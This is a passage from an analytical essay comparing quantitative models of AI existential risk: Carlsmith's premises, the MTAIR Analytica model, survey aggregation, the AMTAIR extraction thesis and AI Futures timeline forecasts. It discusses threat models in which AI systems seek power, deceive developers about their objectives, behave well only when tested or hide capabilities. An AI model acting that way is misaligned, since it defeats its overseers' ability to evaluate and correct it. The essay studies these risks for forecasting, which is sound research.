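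In May 2022 Carlsmith added notes to the report saying that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. He left the six figures in the table unchanged and did not say which of them he would now revise or what evidence had changed his mind. Setting the first two premises, on feasibility and incentives, to 100 percent would raise the product only to 9.9 percent. Carlsmith is unlikely to have become certain of either, so he probably also grew more pessimistic about at least one later premise, though a larger allowance for other scenarios could explain part of the rise.

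### The 2023 Analytica model

Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023), in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, turned the six premises into an interactive model as part of the MTAIR project. The user sets a probability for each premise with a slider, and the software multiplies them. One example in their article gives an existential risk of 0.37 percent, which they say many AI safety specialists would consider extremely optimistic.

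The user can also load other people's answers. Open Philanthropy had asked several researchers to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the same probabilities. The reviewers' median total is 9.15 percent, but the totals vary enormously. A few reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept the six-part breakdown.

Martin and colleagues represent this disagreement as meta-uncertainty, replacing each single estimate with a distribution. They use a logit-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the odds is normally distributed, so every draw falls between 0 and 1. For example, an estimate of 0.65 has log-odds of 0.62. If the standard deviation of the log-odds is 1, about two thirds of the draws fall between 0.41 and 0.83. The model takes the median of each distribution from whichever estimates the user selects and sets the variance of the log-odds to match the variance among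 the reviewers.

Each Monte Carlo run multiplies six randomly drawn probabilities, one for each premise, to give a probability of catastrophe. In one of the article's curves, half of the resulting probabilities are below 1 percent and a tenth are above 15 percent.

Martin and colleagues interpret the curve as the spread of expert opinion, so that an expert has a 50 percent chance of putting the risk below 1 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' own median of 9.15 percent. The curve describes hypothetical experts, because the model draws an estimate for each premise independently and can combine one reviewer's optimism about alignment with another's optimism about containing the damage. This explains some of the gap, and the choice of reviewers may explain more of it.

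The model also includes what forecasters call the outside view, which judges an argument by how similar arguments or events have turned out. For example, many past predictions of catastrophe were wrong, which is a reason to doubt this one, but humans have displaced other species, which is a reason to take it seriously. The user enters a probability of catastrophe based on this kind of evidence and decides how much weight to give it relative to Carlsmith's premises.

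These weights strongly affect the estimate. If the premises give 5 percent and the outside view gives 1 percent, a simple weighted average is 4 percent when the premises get three times the weight of the outside view, and 3 percent when the weights are equal. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which put more weight on the outside view than the default setting did. Following their advice would change a user's estimate even if the user had learned nothing new about AI systems.

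The same thing happened on a larger scale in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a personal estimate built from eleven claims. The author's detailed argument gives 42.22 percent, and outside-view doubts reduce this to 17.42 percent. The author attributes most of the final figure's rise since the previous version to discounting the detailed argument less heavily, and only a modest part to new evidence.

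### Why the median falls and the mean hardly moves

Martin and colleagues tested how adding meta-uncertainty to Carlsmith's own estimates changes the overall risk estimate. With no meta-uncertainty, the estimated risk was 5 percent. As they widened the six distributions, the median fell to about 0.75 percent at the edge of their graph, and it would continue to fall beyond that. This seems to imply that people who know less about AI should worry less about it.

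A smaller example shows how uncertainty about the premises can lower the median without changing the mean. Suppose catastrophe requires two premises to be true, each with probability 0.5, so its probability is 0.25. Now suppose an analyst thinks each premise's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the other. The four equally likely products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, with a median of 0.09 and a mean of 0.25. One low factor is enough to make a product low, so most runs come out low, and a few very high ones keep the mean unchanged.

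Martin and colleagues explain the stable mean with a formula that follows from the definition of covariance:

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here E stands for the mean, and the covariance is positive when x and y tend to be high together. Independent draws have zero covariance, so the mean of the product equals the product of the means. The same holds for six independent premises.

In their model the mean of the product does fall slightly, because they hold each premise's median fixed instead of its mean. As a logit-normal distribution widens around a fixed median, its mean moves towards 0.5, and four of Carlsmith's six estimates are above 0.5. The fall is barely visible over the range they plot, but with unlimited meta-uncertainty every premise's draw would be close to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The mean of the product would then be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 percent.

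The mean is the right summary for someone who wants to know the probability of catastrophe. If a fair coin decides whether you face a 1 percent risk or a 49 percent risk, your risk is 25 percent. Martin and colleagues add that the fall in the median depends on how the modeller words the problem. If humanity instead survives only by solving two problems, each with probability 0.5, catastrophe has probability 0.75. Adding the same uncertainty as before raises the median to 0.91 and again leaves the mean unchanged, so judged by the median, uncertainty now seems to increase the risk.

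The assumption of zero covariance is much easier to dispute. In the two-premise example, suppose the probabilities are always both 0.1 or both 0.9. Their product is then either 0.01 or 0.81, and its mean rises from 0.25 to 0.41. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the real covariances are probably not zero, but their model cannot represent them. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) similarly argues of a model made of successive layers that, for someone with no idea how likely each layer is to fail, the structural relationships between the layers make doom more probable than it might first seem.

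### "Dissolving" AI risk

The dispute about means and medians began with *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which argued that the lower figure was better and that the best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI was about 1.6 percent. Bates originally posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, under the pseudonym Froolow. It was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered prizes for arguments that changed its views about AI.

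Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that respondents had to assume the AI already existed and separate loss of control from deliberate misuse. A simulation then picked one respondent's answer at random for each question, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to study the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations if there should be many.

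| Way of combining the survey answers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average each question (geometric mean of odds), then multiply | 18.7% |
| Mean of the 5,000 simulated products | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the simulated products | 1.6% |
| Mean of the respondents' own products | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the respondents' own products | 2.3% |

A geometric mean of odds averages the logarithms of the odds, so it gives very small probabilities much more influence than an ordinary mean does. About half of the simulated products were below 3 percent, so Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

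One reply on the forum pointed out that the essay's headline figure of 1.6 percent conflicts with its own results. Bates gave a 7.6 percent chance of living in a world where the risk exceeds 35 percent. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 percent, to the overall probability of catastrophe, so the total cannot be 1.6 percent. This seems to rule out 1.6 percent as a probability to act on. Martin and colleagues explain that the method suited the Fermi paradox better because the question there was how probable it is that the number of other civilisations is below one, and wider uncertainty does make very low numbers more probable.

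Bates answered that the distribution mattered more than the choice of average. Someone who buys a house with a 10 percent yearly risk of fire might learn that houses wired by one local electrician have a 50 percent risk and all the others 1 percent. The owner should then find out who did the wiring before buying expensive insurance. Bates thought that funders should likewise try to find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. The survey suggested that the most useful question was whether people could contain a misaligned system. This is a good argument for research, but it assumes that the simulated worlds correspond to facts that someone could discover. These worlds are random mixtures of survey answers, and a respondent who answers 50 percent might believe that the matter is settled but unknown, or that it still depends on what people do.

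The survey also shows how much the independence assumption matters. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the answers gives 9.74 percent, almost exactly the simulated mean, as expected for independent draws. But multiplying each respondent's own answers together and then averaging the products gives 17.3 percent. Missing answers affect this comparison a little, but most of the difference is probably covariance, since people who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others. The simulation removes this correlation by drawing each answer from a different person. That understates the risk if alignment and containment tend to be hard in the same worlds, though there is less reason to keep the correlation if it only reflects some people being gloomier than others.

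### A Bayesian network inside a simulation

Another entry in the contest, also posted on the forum in 2022, criticised Carlsmith's chain for leaving out causes that affect several steps at once. It replaced the chain with a Bayesian network of eleven yes-or-no nodes. For example, the node for a workable design affects whether the AI has misaligned goals, whether it can escape human control, and whether it has enough power to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe requires all three, and someone must also build the system. If all four conditions hold, the probability of catastrophe is 95 percent when people want to deploy the system and 10 percent when they don't.

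For each future year, a Monte Carlo simulation draws 10,000 sets of probabilities and runs the network on each set. The resulting probability of catastrophe is 1.68 percent by 2070 (standard deviation 1.25 percentage points) and 6.53 percent by 2100 (standard deviation 4.32 percentage points).

Unlike the Analytica model, this one allows conditioning, which the essay demonstrates by setting the node "AI built" to true. This raises the 2070 figure from 1.68 to 5.32 percent. It also changes the probabilities of the node's causes. A workable design and an affordable system each start at 65 percent, and since nobody can build the AI without both, both probabilities must rise to 100 percent.

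The demonstration uses a hypothetical question, though, and no real evidence. The network has no node for an evaluation or an incident, so a modeller would have to add one and supply its likelihoods. After an observation, the surrounding simulation would also need to give more weight to the sets of probabilities that made that observation likely, a step the essay doesn't describe. Many of the conditional probabilities are also the author's own placeholders, which the essay marks by colour to show which ones most need better estimates.

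### What a new evaluation would change

Suppose evaluators find that a leading AI system behaves well only when it believes someone is testing it. The Analytica model has no node for this finding, so the user has to decide which sliders it affects and how far to move them.

The obvious premise to update first is premise 3, on the difficulty of alignment, which Carlsmith put at 40 percent. If the finding is twice as likely when the premise is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 2:3 to 4:3 and the premise becomes 57 percent probable. With his other estimates unchanged, the probability of catastrophe rises from 5.1 to 7.3 percent. If the finding is five times as likely, the premise rises to 77 percent and catastrophe to 9.9 percent. The model provides no likelihoods for choosing between these results. Its description of the outside-view inputs also presents credence, a degree of belief,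 as similar to or synonymous with likelihood, although the two have different roles in Bayes' rule.

The finding should also affect premise 4. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many alignment problems before deployment, and he expects warning shots, smaller failures that could prompt people to respond in time. A developer who catches a system behaving this way may decide not to release it. If the user raises premise 3 to 57 percent but lowers premise 4 from 65 to 45 percent, the total goes back to 5.1 percent. Two careful users could therefore disagree about whether the same evaluation raised the risk. The workshop participants complained that the model did not make clear how detecting misalignment would affect deployment decisions.

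Narrower premises would make evidence easier to use. The participants suggested replacing "advanced capability" with skills that evaluators can measure, such as hacking or producing propaganda. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to more specific claims, such as that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or deployment. A test can address that claim directly, but a modeller would still have to judge how strongly the claim bears on premise 3.

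### Does meta-uncertainty measure openness to evidence?

Martin and colleagues remark that meta-uncertainty indicates how much new information would change a person's beliefs. This is true for the beta distributions used earlier to estimate a test's detection rate, because the same rate applies to many trials. But each of Carlsmith's premises concerns something that either happens by 2070 or does not.

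For such premises, the spread of reviewers' estimates can be unrelated to how much new evidence would change them. Suppose every reviewer gives a premise a probability of 0.5, but an experiment next month will settle it. The spread is zero, yet every estimate is about to move by 0.5. Other reviewers' estimates might range from 0.1 to 0.9 even though no experiment would change their minds. The Analytica model takes its spread from disagreement between people, and we cannot infer from that disagreement what would persuade any of them.

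A distribution would measure responsiveness if it described what a person expects to believe after seeing some particular evidence. By Bayes' rule, the mean of such a distribution must equal the person's present belief. Carlsmith concludes in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that nobody should think it more than 50 percent likely that their probability will later double, or more than 10 percent likely that it will rise tenfold. So when he put the risk at 5 percent in 2021, he should have given himself at most an even chance of ever reaching 10 percent. He passed 10 percent about a year later. This does not show that he made a mistake, since things with a probability below one half often happen.

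Researchers can also ask people directly what would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and specialists. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers they expected to change their beliefs the most.

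Answers of this kind contain the likelihoods that the Analytica model lacks. Suppose someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent would move to 8 percent if AI systems passed a certain test by 2030 and to 3 percent if they did not, and gives the systems a 40 percent chance of passing. These figures are consistent, since 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5. A pass would raise the odds of catastrophe from 5:95 to 8:92, so this person considers a pass about 1.65 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If they write that ratio down in advance, anyone can later check whether they updated as planned.

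### The five questions

Users can incorporate new evidence into the Analytica model only by manually changing the probabilities of the six premises, the outside-view estimates or the weights. The model has no likelihoods for calculating how much a result should change any of them.

The simulation cannot use observed harm to update beliefs about the causes of that harm. It calculates forward from the premises, and its runs contain only probabilities, so they include no simulated events to compare with a real incident. A modeller could weight each run by how probable it makes the evidence, but would first need to add a node for incidents that cause less than the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4.

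The modellers can change the model's structure, and they propose two alternatives. One merges Carlsmith's six premises into three, and the other treats survival as needing several things to go right. They would like to compare models of both kinds, but in 2023 they had built only the version based on Carlsmith's report. They want this comparison because people disagree about how to frame the problem, but they do not say what evidence would make them prefer one structure to another.

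Martin and colleagues give many different figures, but these come from using different reviewers, weights and amounts of meta-uncertainty. Martin and colleagues don't compare estimates from before and after a test result or an incident. Carlsmith raised his own estimate from 5 percent to more than 10 percent, but he doesn't identify the evidence that changed his mind in his notes, so nobody else can repeat the update.

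## AMTAIR and the attempt to build networks automatically from texts

MTAIR's map was slow to draw, and nobody seems to have kept it up to date. If a program could turn a written argument into a network within minutes, modellers could rebuild the network whenever the argument changed. Valentin Meyer, then a master's student at the University of Bayreuth, set out to write such a program, AMTAIR (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling). His thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), describes how language models turn texts into Bayesian networks. He says the networks make it possible to compare worldviews and evaluate policies, and that they can be updated live from prediction markets. The thesis prints much of the prototype's code, which shows how much of this the prototype could do.

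### From a passage to a graph

The thesis's design chapter, *AMTAIR*, divides the work into five stages. The program cleans up the document, a language model extracts the argument, a parser converts the result into a table, a library builds the network from the table, and a web page displays it. The language model extracts the structure first and then the probabilities, so that a person can check the graph before the model adds probabilities to it.

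The first step uses ArgDown, a plain-text notation for arguments. Each claim gets a name, a description and a list of possible states, with its causes indented beneath it. Meyer illustrates this with a short passage in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably improve itself rapidly, the resulting systems could seek power, and this would threaten humanity "without solved alignment". The extracted graph is a chain of four nodes: AGI development, intelligence explosion, power-seeking and existential risk. Although the danger described in the passage depends on alignment, the graph has no node for it, so there would be no obvious place to enter a finding about alignment.

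Carlsmith's report yields a larger graph with 23 nodes. One node represents whether developers deploy potentially misaligned systems. Its parents are the strength of the incentives to build such systems and whether the systems deceive people about their objectives.

In the second step, the program writes a question for every probability it wants, such as how likely deployment is if incentives are strong and the AI is deceptive. The language model answers with the author's own figures where it finds any and estimates the rest. The answers go into BayesDown, Meyer's extension of ArgDown. For the deployment node they form this conditional probability table:

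| Incentives to build | AI deceives people | Probability of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 0.90 |
| Strong | No | 0.75 |
| Weak | Yes | 0.60 |
| Weak | No | 0.30 |

BayesDown files label these entries "posteriors", but they are ordinary conditional probabilities, and no observation has gone into them.

A table like this is enough for conditioning. Suppose strong incentives have probability 0.8, as in Carlsmith's report, and assume a probability of 0.22 for deception. Deployment then has probability 0.70, which is also the overall figure in Meyer's file. If developers withheld a system, the probability of strong incentives would fall from 0.80 to 0.58. If a law forced them to withhold it, that probability would stay at 0.80, because withholding the system would no longer be evidence about their incentives.

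### How many numbers, and where they come from

A node with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' states, so three parents require 8 and ten would require 1,024. In the graph that Meyer's parser produces from the Carlsmith file, three nodes have three parents each, and the whole network needs 57 numbers. Carlsmith's argument supplies six, and the language model has to infer nearly all the others, so the network reflects the model's estimates much more than Carlsmith's.

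Meyer fills in any numbers still missing after that using the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the least informative distribution compatible with what is known. For a yes-or-no node about which nothing is known, that means a probability of 0.5. He calls such estimates conservative, but 0.5 greatly overstates the probability of a rare event. For example, his file sets the probability of catastrophe without human disempowerment to 0. If that entry had been missing, the rule would have set it to 0.5, and the overall probability of catastrophe would have been 0.59.

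The program also asks more questions than it needs. It asks separately about both states of each node, and for the overall probability of every node as well as its table. For the Carlsmith graph this makes 130 questions. The extra answers can contradict the others, because the overall probability of a node with parents already follows from the tables.

The file's stored overall probabilities and its conditional tables contradict each other at the most important node, existential catastrophe. The file gives catastrophe an overall probability of 0.05, which is Carlsmith's conclusion. But it also gives human disempowerment a probability of 0.208, and catastrophe given disempowerment a probability of 0.95, which together imply about 0.20 for catastrophe. The figure 0.208 is the product of Carlsmith's first three premises, so it seems to be on the wrong node. His figure for disempowerment is 0.054.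 The display code labels each node with its stored overall probability, so users see 0.05 rather than the 0.20 that the tables imply.

The same thing happens in the textbook network that Meyer uses as a first test, in which rain and a sprinkler can both wet the grass. The file gives the sprinkler a probability of 0.45 and wet grass 0.32, but the tables imply the reverse. Meyer checked for coherence by testing whether each distribution sums to 1, and swapped values pass that test. People make such mistakes too. The thesis's background chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, lists six probabilities for Carlsmith's premises that differ from his and gives their product as 5 percent, when it is 6.4 percent.

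### What a warning shot would change

Meyer reports 29 arrows in the Carlsmith network, but the table his parser prints contains only 18. Four of the 23 nodes have no arrows, including existential catastrophe, so in this version evidence about other nodes could not change the probability of catastrophe. The parser infers causes from indentation, and the line for human disempowerment starts at the left margin, so the parser treats it as a separate argument. The excerpt in the design chapter indents that line by one space, which would restore the link.

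A more serious problem would remain, because the only arrow from the graph's node for warning shots runs to society's ability to correct problems, not to the difficulty of alignment or to power-seeking. If a weaker AI system tried to seize resources and someone entered this as a warning shot, conditioning on it would change the probability that society corrects the problem, but not the probability that alignment is hard. If warning shots make correction more likely, as Carlsmith expects, the incident could only lower the estimated risk.

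This may be a fair summary of one passage in Carlsmith's report, since he discusses warning shots mainly as a prompt to act. But an incident is also evidence about its causes. To update the network on incidents, a modeller would add an arrow from the difficulty of alignment to warning shots and estimate the probability of a warning shot both if alignment is hard and if it is not. An author arguing for a conclusion has little reason to state these two likelihoods, so a program that extracts what the author wrote will not find them.

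### What ran and what Meyer proposed

The notebook printed in the thesis does not extract Carlsmith's argument from his report. The extraction step fails because a library for reading PDF files is missing, and the notebook then uses a ready-made Carlsmith file. Installing the library would not have been enough, since the printed prompt has no placeholder for the document's text. Meyer writes that AMTAIR converted the report within minutes, so he presumably ran the extraction some other way.

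| Part of AMTAIR | State in the 2025 thesis |
|---|---|
| Extraction of structure by a language model | Code written, printed run fails |
| Parser and question generator | Run on the Carlsmith file |
| Interactive display | Built, labels nodes with stored probabilities |
| Reasoning from effects to causes | Reported for the rain and sprinkler network |
| Comparison of policies | Worked example in prose |
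| Links to forecasting platforms | Design only |
| Continuous updating from new evidence | Future research |

The policy example is a rule requiring developers to certify a system's safety before they deploy it. Meyer assumes that the rule lowers the probability of deploying a misaligned system from 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2, and he reports that existential risk falls from about 5 percent to about 1.2 percent. Scaling the risk in proportion to deployment gives the same answer without a network (5 × 0.17 / 0.7 ≈ 1.2). The result depends almost entirely on how effective he assumes certification to be, which he supports only by citing similar regulations in other fields.

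### Tests against human readers

Two people experienced in formal logic extracted by hand the arguments of Carlsmith's report and of a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI could add to existential risk. According to an appendix, *The Validation Frontier*, they agreed on about 85 percent of the main causal relations and 70 percent of the nodes. Their probabilities correlated at only about 0.6, and some differed by 30 percentage points. If two careful readers cannot agree on the numbers in a text, the text probably does not contain them, and a better language model would not find them either.

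There is little evidence for even this much. Another appendix, *Bucknall Case Study*, contains two extractions of the second paper that are almost identically worded and include no probabilities. Two people working separately would be very unlikely to describe every node in the same words, so the appendix may contain two copies of one reader's work.

Those percentages compare the readers with each other. For the program itself, the validation appendix reports F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.80 on structure. F1 combines the share of correct items the program finds with the share of its items that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The appendix also reports that 70 percent of the extracted probabilities were within 0.15 of the experts' estimates. It would be unwise to rely on these scores, because the appendix does not state how many texts or probabilities they cover, and the design chapter leaves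 comprehensive validation to future work and describes what an assessment "would likely reveal".

Larger tests were possible. *CausalGraphBench* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) provides 35 causal graphs for testing how well language models construct them. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025), which describes another system for risk assessment, reports an F1 score of 0.94 for finding the parts of arguments in a standard annotated collection and 0.81 for classifying the relations between them. Neither shows how well a program recovers an author's probabilities. Meyer's code defaults to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and current models would surely make fewer structural mistakes.

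### Linking a network to forecasts

Meyer planned to keep the networks current by connecting them to forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, where people publish probabilities for future events. A program would match each platform question to a node, combine the forecasts and update the network, perhaps daily for slow-moving questions and immediately after a critical event. He concedes that the matching is hard. For instance, a question about AGI by 2030 corresponds only roughly to a node for whether the kind of AI system Carlsmith describes exists.

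A forecast also differs from an observation because it is a conclusion other people have already drawn from the evidence. This causes little trouble for a node without parents, since the forecast can replace the prior. But suppose a platform gives deployment, a node with parents, a probability of 0.80 when the network has 0.70. The forecasters may expect stronger incentives or more deception, or they may think developers are more willing to deploy whatever the circumstances. Each explanation calls for a different change to the network, and the forecast alone doesn't show which is right. Linking the network to forecasts would amount to re-elicitation from a crowd, with the same risk of counting a test result twice.

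Conditional forecasts would be more useful. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces a tree of them by McCaslin and colleagues (2024), whose experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 17 percent. They would raise it to 31.6 percent after a certain kind of warning shot by 2030 and lower it to 14.3 percent without one. The rise from 17 to 31.6 percent implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, meaning that the experts consider the warning shot about 2.3 times as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not. The extracted Carlsmith network lacks such a ratio.

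The figures would need adjustment first. The experts gave the warning shot a probability of 37 percent, which makes the weighted average 20.7 percent instead of 17. Mismatches like this can arise when researchers average each answer across experts separately. Still, a network with such a node could update on a real event by a rule that the experts had set beforehand.

### Does a newer text count as evidence?

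Without such links, updating an AMTAIR network means running the program again on newer texts. A network rebuilt from Carlsmith's report with its 2022 notes could record his higher overall estimate, but it could not show what he had learned. Because he left his six probabilities unchanged, the language model would have to invent new table entries to fit that estimate.

Rebuilding a network from newer texts therefore mostly means eliciting judgments again, with published authors as the panel. This has some value, because authors respond to evidence, and a shift across many of them is probably informative. But ten essays may all react to the same evaluation, and a program that treated them as independent sources would count that evaluation ten times. Authors who have not changed their minds may also publish nothing new.

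The extraction also adds noise. Meyer acknowledges that two runs on the same text can produce slightly different structures and probabilities. According to the appendix, three in ten extracted probabilities differ from the experts' estimates by more than 15 percentage points, so a change like the earlier one in Carlsmith's third premise, from 40 to 57 percent, could easily be an artefact. Anyone comparing an old network with a new one should first run the program several times on each text to see how much the results vary.

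A newer text does provide evidence for updating a model when it reports an observation and how probable that observation was under each hypothesis. For example, a paper might state that a test caught 14 of 20 systems trained to hide a capability. A program could extract those counts and use them to revise an estimated detection rate. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* explores a related method, in which researchers use a language model's estimates as priors and combine them with real data. AMTAIR's prompts cover the author's causal model but not the data behind it.

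### Later work

No later version of AMTAIR seems to have appeared, and nobody else seems to have published results using it. Others have since taken up the general idea. Marx (2026), in *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling*, uses a language model to extract causal chains from a single document about biological risks. His program merges near-duplicate nodes, gives each node a prior distribution and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It then ranks the nodes partly by how useful it would be to know their true values. Researchers can use this ranking to decide which evidence to collect first, though the ranking itself does not update the model.

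*News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) uses news reports instead of the arguments Meyer uses. News reports at least concern events, but the number of reports depends partly on what journalists choose to cover.

### The five questions

AMTAIR gets its evidence from texts, whose authors have already interpreted it. A user could also set a node to an observed state, but the Carlsmith network has no node for an evaluation result, and its node for warning shots lacks the arrows needed for an incident to change the network's probabilities about alignment.

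The conditional probability tables can serve as likelihoods for the few nodes that someone might observe, such as deployment. A language model estimated most of the entries in these tables, and the thesis does not mark which ones came from Carlsmith.

The software library Meyer chose supports conditioning, so observed harm could in principle change beliefs about its causes. For the Carlsmith network, someone would first have to add the missing link to catastrophe and fix the contradictory probabilities.

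AMTAIR does best on the fourth question. A new text can add variables that no earlier modeller thought of, and building a new graph takes minutes. However, the program cannot detect when evidence does not fit the existing graph. The thesis's conclusion warns that models quickly become outdated without sustained effort, and leaves it to future research to track how extracted models change as their source documents do.

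Meyer published one network for Carlsmith's argument but did not rebuild it from a later text or condition it on a real event, so the network's output has not changed in response to new evidence.

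## The AI Futures Project's timeline simulations and their revisions

Many pathways to catastrophe require AI systems that do not exist yet, so a risk estimate for a given year depends on when those systems arrive. Carlsmith's first premise addresses only whether they will be feasible by 2070. The AI Futures Project, a research group, simulates when AI will take over the work of AI research. Its first model supported *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which this happens during 2027. The group has since revised its forecast five times, which makes it possible to see how much of each change came from evidence.

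### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, supplies the models' original input. It times people on software tasks, gives AI systems the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each system's chance of success to the time people needed. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes two figures that METR reads off this curve. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which a system should succeed half the time, and the 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it should succeed four times in five. A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, though the AI may finish them much faster.

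If horizons grow exponentially, a forecaster can turn a required horizon into a waiting time:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

For example, going from 4-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, takes 5.4 doublings. METR's first report found a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025, which gives 38 months. The trend from 2024 onward was faster, and a doubling time of 4 months gives 22 months. The choice of years to fit therefore moves the forecast date by 16 months.

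### The model behind AI 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. A company with this system could use 5 percent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each coding 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The first method extends the horizon trend, using a Monte Carlo simulation that draws most of the inputs from lognormal distributions. Lifland's estimates were as follows.

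| Input | Median | 80 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Current 80 percent horizon | 15 minutes | Fixed |
| Required horizon | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Time to make the system fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal systems over public ones (subtracted) | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

A year here means 2,000 working hours. Lifland thought a horizon of six months would be enough if METR's tasks resembled real work and its human testers were top experts. He raised the requirement to ten years because the tasks are tidier than real projects and the testers are less skilled than top experts. Jurkovic required only a month and a half.

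Each run also draws a shape for the trend. Lifland gave a probability of 0.45 to exponential growth, 0.45 to superexponential growth (in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before), and 0.1 to growth that slows down. The simulation then speeds up progress as AI systems begin to help with research.

The second method starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for abilities the benchmark does not test. For example, Lifland's median was 3 months for handling large codebases and 6 months for working without automatic feedback. His seven medians add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 rate of progress. The draws are correlated, so if one ability takes a long time to achieve in a run, the others tend to as well. The Analytica model of Carlsmith's premises could not represent such correlations.

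Lifland's medians were August 2027 with the first method and December 2028 with the second. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch put their own numbers into the second method and got 2032. Lifland's overall forecast was 2030 because he also allowed for factors outside the models.

### titotal's criticism

titotal, a pseudonymous writer, published a long critique of these methods. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a largely admiring response, much of it attacks the superexponential curve as unjustified.

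Lifland's medians show how much the shape of the curve matters. Growing the time horizon from 15 minutes to 10 years takes 16.3 doublings, which is 73 months at a constant 4.5 months each, but 37 months if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The shrinking doubling times add up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the curve passes any required horizon, whether one month or 1,200 years, within that time.

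If METR had measured a current horizon of 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, the forecast date for reaching a ten-year horizon would be about 27 months later under the exponential trend, but only 4 months later under the superexponential trend. The superexponential forecast therefore hardly depends on the measurement it extrapolates from.

Lifland partly answers this in his notes on the May 2025 revision. He writes that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also give superexponential growth a lower probability. That is reasonable, but the original simulation left the adjustment to the user. The revised one makes superexponential growth more likely as horizons lengthen.

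The authors conceded several of titotal's other points. They acknowledged that a graph they had shared on social media did not show a typical run of the model. They withdrew an argument for superexponential growth based on companies releasing systems sooner after training them. They agreed that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model, but defended their guess at its maximum score as better than fitting no curve at all.

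### Five revisions

The later versions forecast two further milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher makes the human researchers unnecessary as well. The rows below concern different events, so their shifts cannot be added together.

| Revision | New evidence | Main changes | Movement of the median |
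|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | No new test results | Diminishing returns to research, new treatment of superexponential growth | Lifland's superhuman coder 18 months later by the first method, 15 by the second |
| December 2025 | Slower growth than expected in 80 percent horizons | New structure, corrected bug, lower growth of computing power and staff | Superhuman coder about 5 years later, at Lifland's median settings |
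| April 2026 | Revised METR tasks and three new AI systems | Shorter doubling time, lower required horizon | Kokotajlo's automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 |
| August 2026 | Staff surveys, company revenue, tests of research judgement | Two more ways to date the automated coder, time for retraining | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic | Selection of matching runs, several simpler extrapolations | Kokotajlo's superhuman AI researcher from about the end of 2028 to 2027 |

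The largest single change in May 2025 was a better treatment of diminishing returns, which shifted the first method's forecast by 13 months. The original model had implicitly assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, so AI that doubled the speed of research would double the rate of progress indefinitely.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods in December. In it, horizons depend on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. Effective compute in turn depends on the company's staff, its experiments and the help it gets from AI. In the simulation, AI first automates coding, then automates "research taste" (the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them), and then improves further towards superintelligence.

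With Lifland's median settings, the projected arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller speed-up from AI before that milestone, about one to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, about one to counting the computing power needed for experiments, and the last to new parameter estimates. Only 0.6 of that last year reflects 80 percent horizons that had grown more slowly than expected, though the lower growth projections may also draw on new data. The project says that its modelling improvements changed its views more than new evidence did.

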